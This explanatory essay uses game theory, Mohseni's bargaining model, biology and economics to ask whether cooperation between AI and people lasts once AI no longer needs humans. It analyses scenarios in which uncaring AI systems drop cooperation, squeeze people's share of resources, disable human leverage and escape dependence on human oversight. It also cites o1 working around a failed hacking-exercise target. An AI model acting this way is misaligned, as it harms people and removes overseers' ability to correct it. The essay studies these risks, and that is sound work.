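# Does cooperation between AI agents, and between AI and humans, last once it stops paying?

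## How repeated dealings sustain cooperation, and how the gains can end

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or company with little supervision, and some of those tasks now involve dealing with other AI agents. Suppose a bakery chain's agent buys flour every week from a mill's agent. The mill's agent could slip in a cheaper grade, which the bakeries would notice only after baking with it. The bakeries' agent could invent a complaint and hold back part of the payment. For a year neither cheats, because it would lose the next week's business. Then both learn that the contract ends tomorrow and won't be renewed, so they no longer have that reason to be honest.

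Neither agent may have a reason to deal fairly over the last delivery. If both could see that coming, it is also unclear why they dealt fairly the week before. The same problem arises on a larger scale between AI systems and people. Each side cooperates partly because it gains from doing so, and the gains can stop.

The flour contract is invented, but AI agents already make similar trades. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long marketplace in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for employees of the company's San Francisco office, with an AI on both sides of every deal. NDTV reported that the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. By the summer of 2026, agents were negotiating supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), and Mastercard had launched a service that lets agents complete transactions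 among themselves.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. To defect is to take the action that benefits oneself at the cost of a partner who is cooperating. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

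| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are customarily labeled T = 5, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

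The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not defect in every round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the mathematician John Nash wrote to Flood and Dresher that a game with a fixed number of rounds differs from one in which another round is always possible, and described a strategy that can sustain cooperation in the second kind.

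### How the future disciplines the present

That strategy is now called grim trigger. An agent cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects forever. Whether this works depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to this one, after allowing for the chance that there is no next round. An agent that values next week's money as highly as this week's, but sees a 10 per cent chance each week that the contract will lapse, has δ = 0.9.

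Take an agent whose partner plays grim trigger. If it always cooperates, it collects R in every round, and the discounted total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If it defects now, it collects T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that condition into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

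**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change this calculation, because the players face the same future in every round. The threat is also credible. Once one player has defected, the other will defect forever, and Ozdaglar (2010) shows in *Repeated Games* that defecting is then the best reply. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

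The top of the fraction, T − R, is the one-off profit from cheating. The bottom is that same profit plus R − P, the gain from cooperation in each later round. If the gain shrinks while T and P stay put, the patience required climbs towards 1:

| Reward R | Profit from cheating once (T − R) | Gain per round (R − P) | Minimum δ | Average rounds left, counting this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
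| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 20 |

The last column treats δ only as the chance of another round, so the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). At R = 1 the gain is zero, and no δ below 1 is enough to sustain cooperation.

When R in this table is below 2.5, the agents would do better by taking turns exploiting each other, getting 5 one week and 0 the next. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that researchers often require 2R > T + S to exclude this, so the lower rows apply only to partners who cannot take turns in this way. Smaller stakes alone do not make cooperation harder to sustain. If the profit from cheating and the gain from cooperating both halve, the threshold stays at 0.5, so a contract for half as much flour is about as safe as the full one. The danger comes when the gain from honest trade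 shrinks to almost nothing while the profit from cheating stays the same.

The folk theorem, the general result on repeated games, says that almost any pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough, the game has no known end, and each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Cooperation is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem does not cover impatient players or, in the prisoner's dilemma, players who know which round is the last.

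In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but many still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, most of whom played games that ended at random. By their seventh such game, about 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the opening round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it could not.

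Doubt about the partner probably explains some of this. The threshold doesn't depend on the sucker's payoff S, because the derivation assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. If an agent instead thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula gives a required δ of 0.6 for the payoffs used here. Their data show more cooperation in games that meet the formula's stricter condition, though some of those games still had little cooperation.

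### Backward induction

If the game lasts exactly three rounds and both agents know this, they can use backward induction, which means working out the best action in the last round first, then in the round before it, and so on to the start.

In round three, neither agent can be punished later for defecting, so they face an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma and both defect. In round two, both know that round three will bring mutual defection whatever they do now, so cooperating would earn them nothing later and they defect again. The same reasoning leads them to defect in round one. Each agent finishes with 3 points, whereas cooperating in every round would have given each of them 9.

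Cooperation unravels from the last round backwards. Ignoring discounting, an agent that cooperates twice and defects in round three, against a partner who cooperates to the end, collects 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 instead of 9. The partner can work this out too, and if both defect in round three, each collects 7. Either agent could then get 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 by defecting from round two, but if both do, each gets 5. An agent that then defects from the start collects 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and if both do, each gets 3.

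Ozdaglar proves that if a one-round game has a single equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does, repeating it any known, finite number of times, not just three, leads to that equilibrium in every round. If the game has two equilibria, players can still cooperate in the earlier rounds even when they know which round is last. As a course on MIT OpenCourseWare explains, they can play the better equilibrium in the last round as a reward for cooperating, or the worse one as a punishment for not doing so.

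The argument is valid, but it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also remain certain after a long run of cooperative moves that, according to the argument, no rational player would make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues in which a player believes there is some chance that its partner simply copies the player's previous move. That belief is enough to allow equilibria in which both players defect only near the end.

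Whether partners share knowledge of the end date also matters. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models partners who each privately know a deadline by which the game must stop. Cooperation can survive in that model even when the two deadlines are so strongly correlated that the end is almost common knowledge. So it could matter whether the flour agents learned of the end from one message to both or were told separately. How people and language models behave when they know the last round is a question for experiments.

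### Four ways the gains can end

The simplest ending is a last round that everyone knows about in advance. The payoffs stay the same, with mutual cooperation still worth 3 to each side, but δ drops to zero in that round.

The gains can also end because one partner becomes dispensable. Suppose the bakery chain builds a mill of its own. The contract may have no end date, and the old mill needs its customer as much as ever, but for the bakeries R has fallen to about P. The party that still needs the relationship may find this out later than the other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI's independence from people as θ, the fraction of its full output that it can produce without humans. In this model, an AI that cares nothing for people will give them at most a share 1 − θ of the resources in exchange for their cooperation, which is a tenth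 when θ = 0.9.

The gains from cooperation can end in a third way, when the cooperation succeeds. Suppose three agents pool their bids to win a licence worth 90, intending to take 30 each. Once they hold it, cooperation has nothing more to produce, and only the division remains. If two of them can run the licence alone, expelling the third agent raises their shares to 45 each. Because their gains from cooperating are already in the past, coalitions that have won need separate treatment from traders at the end of a contract.

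Finally, future dealings can lose value even when there is no last round, because the stakes shrink from year to year or each renewal is less likely than the one before. This need not have the same effect as a known ending, as an example in Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) shows. In their game, δ starts close to 1 and declines towards one half without ever reaching it. Mutual cooperation yields 2, mutual defection 0, and cooperating alone −3. If defecting against a cooperator yields 5, no cooperation is possible in equilibrium, however slowly δ declines, but if it yields 4 and the decline is slow enough, cooperation can last.

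The grim-trigger threshold explains the difference. With a temptation of 5, the threshold is (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6, and δ eventually falls below that and stays there. Mutual cooperation cannot hold from then on, and by backward induction it cannot hold in any earlier round either. With a temptation of 4, the threshold is exactly 0.5, and δ always stays just above it. Even a δ that falls to zero does not always rule out cooperation. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied this case and, for an important class of games, found a condition on the path of δ that determines whether anything beyond the one-round outcome can be sustained.

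### Two ways to measure a bargain

When cooperation becomes less beneficial, the parties may renegotiate before ending it. Judging the new terms requires two easily confused benchmarks. These are the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and the no-interaction baseline, which is what each would have had if they had never met.

Suppose a small workshop earns 10 a week. A large manufacturer, which earns 100, moves in next door and needs the same timber. If the two fail to agree, the manufacturer outbids the workshop for timber and the workshop's earnings fall to 4, while the manufacturer still makes 100. If they work together, they make 112 in total. Their earnings without an agreement, called their disagreement points, add up to 104, leaving a surplus of 8. Splitting that surplus evenly gives the workshop 8 and the manufacturer 104.

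The workshop should accept, because it gets 8 from the deal and would get only 4 if cooperation stopped. The difference, 4, is its gain from cooperation. But it had 10 before the manufacturer came, so it is now worse off, even though nobody has broken a promise or used force and the deal wastes nothing.

Mohseni builds on this gap between two benchmarks. Bargaining protects a party only down to its disagreement point, which is what it gets if no deal is reached. Biologists who call a relationship mutually beneficial compare it with a different baseline, how each party would do living apart. The two benchmarks differ when one side has leverage, meaning it can withhold something its partner needs or harm it, and the partner can do too little in response. The claim that AI and people "will both gain from cooperating" is therefore ambiguous, because it can be true relative to the disagreement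 point but false relative to the baseline.

### Motives and partners

So far we have considered only instrumental cooperation, which an agent maintains only because it serves the agent's other goals. Cooperation can also have a non-instrumental source, such as concern for the partner or a settled habit of keeping one's word. The simplest way to model concern is to add a care parameter, α, between 0 and 1, which is the weight an agent gives to its partner's welfare for its own sake. The agent's own payoff has weight 1 − α. In the last round, against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − α), so the agent cooperates if α is at least 0.4, whatever the value of δ.

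The two kinds of cooperator behave alike in the middle of a long and profitable contract, so a year of honest deliveries is weak evidence about which kind the mill's agent is. They behave differently when the contract is ending, if the agent believes the ending is real.

Cooperation also depends on who the partners are. Two AI agents may be near equals, or copies of one model, and each could in principle inspect the other's code before choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses programs by the philosopher Peter Danielson that play the prisoner's dilemma in roughly this way, and some of them cooperate with their own copies in a single round. Trading agents also act for somebody else, so the bakeries and the mill may have reputations to protect long after the contract between their agents ends.

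Relations between AI and people are less symmetrical than those between AI agents. People have no source code to inspect, and AI systems may come to need people less while people come to need AI more. For now, people have leverage because they decide which systems to restore after a failure. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) analyses AI lineages that face shared risks while humans preferentially restore the aligned ones. Such dependence can favour behaviour that benefits humans but does not guarantee it. The dependence weakens as AI systems invest in restoring themselves and as their numbers outgrow the human effort available.

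### Four views

Writers disagree about what happens to cooperation once the gains are gone. Mohseni thinks cooperation based on exchange ends when the stronger party stops needing the weaker. Others, including the economics writer Noah Smith, think trade can stay worthwhile for the stronger party even if it is better at every task. The economist Robin Hanson and others expect law and reputation to protect partners who are no longer useful. Another view is that cooperation can rest on care or character. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, thinks people's survival depends on AI caring for them as a mother cares for her baby.

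## The view that cooperation ends when the stronger party stops needing the weaker

On this view, an agent that does not care about its partner cooperates only to get the partner's help, and stops once it can do without that help, however long and beneficial the relationship has been. Mohseni gives the fullest statement of the argument, but others had already made it informally.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs have reason to return people's favours only while people can benefit them. Humans often cooperate with other humans but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer. AIs could still gain by cooperating with one another, and Hendrycks expects AI-only groups to outcompete groups that include humans unless the humans add something.

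Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the same reasoning to economies and states. Economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need human labour and thought to run. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the customer is paid for work too. About 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to keep its citizens represented. Even history's worst regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this limit on how badly states can treat people, even if no AI plots against anyone.

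In a 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that someone who owns a thing a very rich buyer values highly still can't sell it to that buyer if the buyer can get it more cheaply from anyone else.

### Mohseni's model

In Mohseni's model, the human population and the population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI systems get 1 − x. Mohseni treats AI systems as behaving like goal-seekers whose aims may not match people's, but makes no claim about what goes on inside them.

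The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is the output it gets towards its goal from each unit of resources when it has full human support. People can supply that support, through labour, institutions and infrastructure, only if their share of the resources, x, is at least a minimum, x_min. The AI then produces κ(1 − x). If people receive less, it produces only κθ(1 − x), where θ (theta), its independence, is the fraction of its capability it keeps without that support.

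Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s measures how productive those resources are when humans hold them. Each extra unit of resources raises welfare by less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can reach their old welfare with a smaller share, x_h. That share satisfies s × x_h = 1, so x_h = 1/s.

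If the AI does not care about people at all, when can a deal leave both sides better off than they would be without each other?

1. If the AI keeps everything, it produces κθ. Any deal has to give it more than that.
2. If it gives people something, but less than x_min, it produces κθ(1 − x), which is less than κθ. It has given up resources and got no support in return, so it won't make such a deal.
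3. If it gives people x_min or more, it produces κ(1 − x). This beats κθ only when x is below 1 − θ.
4. People come out ahead of their pre-AI welfare only when x is above x_h.

A deal that benefits both sides therefore needs a share that is at least x_min, above x_h and below 1 − θ. Such a share exists exactly when

**θ < 1 − max(x_min, x_h).**

Capability does not appear in this condition because κ multiplies both sides of the comparison in step 3. An AI that becomes a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times as much from human support, but it could also produce a thousand times as much without that support. A highly capable AI that cannot keep its own power stations running therefore has as much reason to pay people as a less capable one in the same position.

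If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, x_h is 1/5, or 0.2. If x_min is smaller than that, say 0.05, exchange can benefit both sides until θ reaches 0.8. At θ = 0.7, the AI would give up as much as 0.3 of the resources, which is more than people need. At θ = 0.85, it would give up at most 0.15, which is 0.05 less than people need, and skilful negotiation could not make up the difference.

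Mohseni concludes that, past that point, people stay as well off as before only if they can damage the AI's interests enough or if the AI cares about them. On this account, the AI may have to care a great deal, and that care would also have to survive selection among AI systems.

### How a strong bargainer gets there sooner

Meeting the condition means only that a good deal exists, and the parties may settle on a different one. Mohseni assumes they choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. Bargaining power here covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit.

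Like the small workshop's, people's disagreement point can lie below what they had before. Suppose that a breakdown would cost them half of their pre-AI welfare. In the example, they would then be no worse off accepting a share of just 0.076. Applying Mohseni's formulas gives these results:

| Independence θ | Most the AI would give | Human share with equal bargaining power | Human share if the AI has nearly all the power |
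|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

People need 0.2 to be as well off as before. With equal bargaining power, they get less than that once θ passes about 0.63, although a deal could benefit both sides up to θ = 0.8. At θ = 0, the AI can produce nothing without people. Even then, they get less than 0.2 if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, because it has to offer only enough to keep them working and to make refusing no better than accepting.

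Mohseni also traces an illustrative path along which the AI's independence, its bargaining power and the human cost of disagreement all rise together, with s fixed at 3. Exchange stops keeping people above their old welfare when θ is only about 0.34, although a deal that would keep them above it remains possible until θ reaches two thirds. In a wider sweep of 16,384 parameter combinations, such a deal was possible in 62 per cent of cases, but an uncaring AI agreed to one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities, but they suggest that bargaining power deserves about as much attention as independence.

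Economic growth can help people. If AI made resources 25 times as productive in human hands, x_h would be 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 needed to keep people working. Even an AI that bargained as hard as it could would then leave people better off than before AI until θ reached 0.95, because it would still give them that 0.05. So the outcome depends partly on whether human productivity grows faster than the AI's need for people shrinks. But growth can't sustain exchange at θ = 1, where an AI that doesn't care about people loses output on every unit it leaves them, however little they need.

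### The power to impose costs

People could also have leverage from being able to hurt the AI if talks fail, for instance by shutting down data centres. Let γ (gamma) be the damage, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human support. A breakdown then leaves the AI with κ(θ − γ), so it will accept a human share of x_min or more, provided the share is below 1 − θ + γ.

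With θ at 0.9, dependence alone would get people at most 0.1 of the resources. If they could also destroy 0.15 of the AI's potential output, that maximum would rise to 0.25, which is above the 0.2 they need in the example. At θ = 1 they would have only the threat, which would have to be worth more than 0.2.

Capability does matter here. If the damage people can do stays constant while the AI becomes ten times as capable, a threat worth 0.3 of the AI's potential output shrinks to 0.03 of it. Mohseni therefore expects this kind of leverage to fade too, unless people's ability to do damage grows along with AI. An arrangement that rests on threats alone also no longer benefits both sides, because the AI would do better if people weren't there.

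### Suppliers who can be undercut

We have assumed so far that humans bargain as a single party, which they rarely do. Suppose the bakery chain from the flour contract cannot bake without flour, but either of two identical mills could supply all of it. If one mill asks for more than it would earn without the contract, the other can ask for slightly less and take the business. The price falls until the winning mill gains nothing from the contract. Neither mill has any leverage over the bakeries, even though they depend completely on flour.

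Mohseni proves the same result for groups of people who supply an AI. If several identical groups can provide what the AI needs, each ends up with only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. When that payoff is below what a group had before AI, exchange has already failed for that group, even at θ = 0. Suppliers keep their leverage only if no one can undercut them, as with a firm that controls a scarce input or a coalition that sells jointly and holds together.

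This bears on proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control may preserve leverage over AI, but only for whoever holds it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's computing supply and stays above its old level of welfare until θ is about 0.92, even though the AI does not care about it. The other 95 per cent already need the AI to care about them at θ = 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If the majority had as much bargaining power as the elite and as little to lose, it would not need the AI to care about it at θ = 0.5.

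Competition among AIs has the opposite effect. If several AIs bid for human support, they drive the human share up towards 1 − θ. In the earlier example, with θ = 0.7, people's share would rise from 0.17 under equal bargaining power to 0.3, comfortably above what they need. But this maximum still falls as the AIs become more independent, and copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party instead of competing.

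### Parallels in biology and on farms

Biologists have long studied how partnerships between species last and break down. Pea plants, for example, house bacteria in small swellings on their roots called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon in return. If a nodule supplies too little nitrogen, the plant cuts its support for that nodule, which biologists call a sanction.

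Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, grew peas with pairs of bacterial strains that differed only in how much nitrogen they fixed. One strain fixed nitrogen at full strength, one at about 30 per cent, and one not at all. After 28 days, nodules with the 30 per cent strain held significantly fewer nitrogen-fixing cells if the plant also hosted the full-strength strain than if its other partner fixed nothing. The 30 per cent strain was equally productive in both cases, so the plant's treatment of it depended on the alternative partner.

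Plants also cut back support for their bacteria when they can get nitrogen without them. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* describes an experiment on a relative of alfalfa. Heavy fertilisation changed the nodules in ways that indicated sanctioning, and so did bacteria that could not fix nitrogen.

Over decades, the partner itself can get worse. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, inoculated clover with soil from Michigan plots fertilised with nitrogen for 33 years and from unfertilised plots beside them. The clover's preferred partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and a poor-quality set of symbiosis genes was more than 28 times as common in the nodules that formed from that soil. Each change accounted for roughly half of the benefit that the clover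 lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect something comparable for people, because firms and workers who foresee automation will invest less in human skills, which will make people easier to replace.

A yeast experiment comes closest to Mohseni's model because it directly varied how much the partners depended on each other. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) used two engineered strains, each of which made an amino acid that the other needed but could not make. They then added increasing amounts of both amino acids to the broth. With none added, both strains died out. With a little, they survived only together. With more, each could live alone but still did better with its partner. As the amounts rose further, one strain gained at the other's expense, then each did worse together than alone, and finally the faster-growing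 strain drove out the slower one. The strains had competed for the same space and food throughout, so only competition remained once trade lost its value. Mohseni likewise assumes that whatever one side gets, the other loses.

#### The mitochondrion

Some very unequal partnerships do last. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that moved into a host cell long ago. Mohseni replies that such partners survive either because the stronger one still needs them or because it controls their reproduction. Most of the mitochondrion's genes have moved to the host's nucleus, which gives the host control over its survival and reproduction.

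In one case, the host stopped needing the mitochondrion. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, describe their team's discovery of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled gut dweller with no mitochondria. It gets its energy by other means, as many organisms in low-oxygen environments do. Such organisms usually still keep a shrunken mitochondrion, often because it assembles iron–sulphur clusters, which every cell needs for some of its proteins. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for assembling these clusters elsewhere in the cell, and the mitochondrion disappeared.

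The parallel has a limit that favours people, because losing an organelle is extremely rare, as Karnkowska and Hampl stress. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirmed the loss in all three related species examined, but traced it to a single event about 100 million years ago. A dysentery parasite, *Entamoeba histolytica*, also appears to make its iron–sulphur clusters outside its reduced mitochondrion, but it has kept the remnant, probably because it makes sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts. A weak partner can evidently last a long time by doing one minor job, but it may not do well, since a stripped-down remnant kept for one task looks more like a partner on x_min than one on x_h.

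#### The horse

Working horses are the standard economic example. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, although horses had not become worse at ploughing. Yudkowsky explains in his MIRI essay that it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. People still keep horses for riding and racing because they enjoy them, which in Mohseni's terms is closer to care than to exchange.

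Horses, however, owned no land, could not organise and had no say in whether anyone built tractors, whereas people currently own the farms and factories and can see the change coming. They could halt the move to more independent AI while they still have leverage. But Mohseni finds that they might do so even when both sides would gain from continuing, because a party that is growing stronger cannot easily make its promises binding.

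The biological cases also don't show how often partnerships fail. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) lists three ways they break down: the partners turn on each other, switch to new partners, or abandon the relationship. But *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* notes that mutually beneficial partnerships are common even though each side would gain by contributing less. The examples support the mechanism in Mohseni's model, but they are poor evidence of how quickly it would operate between AI and people.

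### Does independence grow with capability?

Capability alone does not end exchange in the model, so the argument also depends on the premise that more capable AI will be more independent, which Mohseni states as an assumption. Two developments would make it true: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If the economy kept creating new tasks that only people could do, θ might never get close to 1.

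θ is the fraction of output that would remain if people withdrew, and it is easy to overestimate because it can be much lower than the fraction of tasks that AI can perform. An AI that could do 99 of the 100 steps in making chips, but could neither do nor bypass the last one, would eventually run out of working hardware, so its long-run independence would be close to zero. That would benefit the people who do the last step, provided that others could not undercut them.

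Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect independence to rise anyway. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people free to move into more complex work. AI may be able to do that work too. Firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind firms that don't, so each has an incentive to rely less on people even if none wants the overall result. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair about timing, because if progress stalled, θ would stay roughly where it was and exchange could go on protecting people until progress resumed.

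Dependence is also risky, which gives the dependent party a reason to escape. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* reports on bacteria that relied on each other for amino acids and came under stress that threatened both. Its explanation for the breakdown is that when a partnership limits how well its members can adapt, becoming independent may be the best way to survive.

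*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* explores a similar pressure on AI systems, using a model of natural selection in which nobody bargains and people restore helpful systems after shared failures. In this model, cooperation can end long before AI is self-sufficient. If a shared failure occurs in 2 per cent of generations and helping people reduces an AI's normal growth by 10 per cent, selection favours AI systems that give no help once their own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of the human capacity to restore them. This holds even if people identify the helpful systems perfectly.

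Cooperation can also end abruptly. When AI systems can invest in their own recovery, the amount of help that selection favours drops straight to zero as soon as such investment protects them more than helping people does. Independence could rise even without better technology, because as AI systems that can partly recover on their own become more numerous, each can expect less help from people. Mohseni's focus on capability leaves out this possibility.

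The same model is somewhat reassuring about the period before that. Where AI systems cannot recover on their own at all, a shrinking human population also weakens them, and they cannot drive human numbers to zero.

### Could an AI simply leave people alone?

Mohseni accepts that an AI with no use for people might also have no conflict with them. If the AI can get everything it wants without affecting what people have, the partnership ends when bargaining fails, but people lose nothing and carry on as they did before AI.

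People end up worse off only if the AI competes with them for some of the same resources. Outbidding them for land, energy and materials would be enough, even without a war. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy whose total output keeps growing while the prices of basic resources rise until many people can no longer afford necessities.

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is big. Earth catches only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. But Yudkowsky points out that $77 is about the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and that Arnault would not hand it over unless he wanted to, even though he could afford it.

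It is hard to fault the argument that having little to lose by giving something up is not a reason to give it up, but the argument is less convincing as a prediction about sunlight. Arnault doesn't give strangers $77, but he doesn't rob them of it either, because he would lose more than he gained. People already have their sunlight, so a good deal depends on what an AI would lose by taking it. Mohseni's condition implies that a fully independent AI would rather leave people the share they need than let talks fail, provided they can do more damage than that share is worth to it. If the share is a few ten-billionths of everything available, a very small capacity for harm would make such a deal possible, as long as people actually had that capacity and the AI could not disable it first. An AI with most of the bargaining power could still push them down to a smaller share.

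The remaining disagreement is about what AI systems will want. Mohseni's bleaker results assume insatiable goals, which more resources always help to achieve, but Mohseni allows that this could be false. The writer Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if the AI's goal is bounded and people care only about what they consume, but not if people also want to be able to correct the AI.

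Yudkowsky doubts that all AIs would be so easily satisfied. He argues that a company whose AI was content with a single solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He also points to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. When the target in a hacking exercise failed to start, o1 found a way to start it and retrieved the answer. This is evidence that o1 would persist at a task its testers had set, which is quite different from seeking ever more resources. The commercial argument is stronger because a single exception is enough to make it hold. If a hundred AIs leave people alone and one large one does not, people can still lose their land and energy to that one, unless the others have some reason to stop it.

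## The view that trade stays worthwhile for the stronger party

Economists commonly argue that a party that is better at every task can still gain from trading with a weaker one. On this view, AI and people could go on trading long after AI has overtaken people at every task. An AI strong enough to take whatever people make might also gain more by leaving them able to make it again the next year.

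### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI and a town both need machines designed and repaired. An hour of the AI's computing time and an hour of the town's labour produce the following:

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Town** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 2.5 designs for each repair it does, while the town gives up only half a design. Economists say the town has a comparative advantage in repairs because it gives up less to do them.

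Say each side has 100 hours and the AI needs 100 repairs. Working alone, the AI spends 25 hours on repairs and makes 750 designs in the other 75. If the town does the repairs instead, in 50 hours, the AI can make 1,000 designs. If it gives the town 1.5 designs per repair, it hands over 150 and keeps 850. The town gets 150 designs for 50 hours of work, in which it could have made only 50 designs itself. Each side is 100 designs better off, and any rate between 0.5 and 2.5 designs per repair would benefit both.

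If the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs, a repair still takes it as long as 2.5 designs, so the range of exchange rates acceptable to both sides stays the same and trade is still worthwhile. But the AI could now do all 100 repairs in two and a half hours, giving up 250 designs out of 10,000 instead of 250 out of 1,000. In Mohseni's terms, the most it would give up for human help has fallen from 25 per cent of its output to 2.5 per cent. Comparative advantage explains why some trade remains worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much the stronger side would lose if the trade stopped.

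### Smith's argument from limited computing power

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. He uses the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

An AI can copy itself, so it is not short of time the way the venture capitalist is. Smith answers that every copy needs computing power, or compute, which is limited at any moment, while people need none. In his example, a unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value working as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor would produce $200. If the same unit could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it as a doctor would waste $1,000, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is five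 times better at it.

Readers objected that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that cheaper AI makes society richer and a richer society finds more uses for AI, so the value of AI's best use keeps rising. That does not necessarily follow, because compute could grow faster than the supply of $2,000 engineering jobs. Some of it would eventually be used for $1,000 medical appointments, and human doctors would compete with it directly.

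Smith concedes a larger exception, which is that comparative advantage protects people only if AI is limited by something people don't also need. It did not save working horses, because the urban land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses. AI and people both need energy. If energy were the only limit on AI, the owners of AI might price other people out, as in the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Smith expects governments to prevent that. He also doubts that energy will be the only limit, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little.

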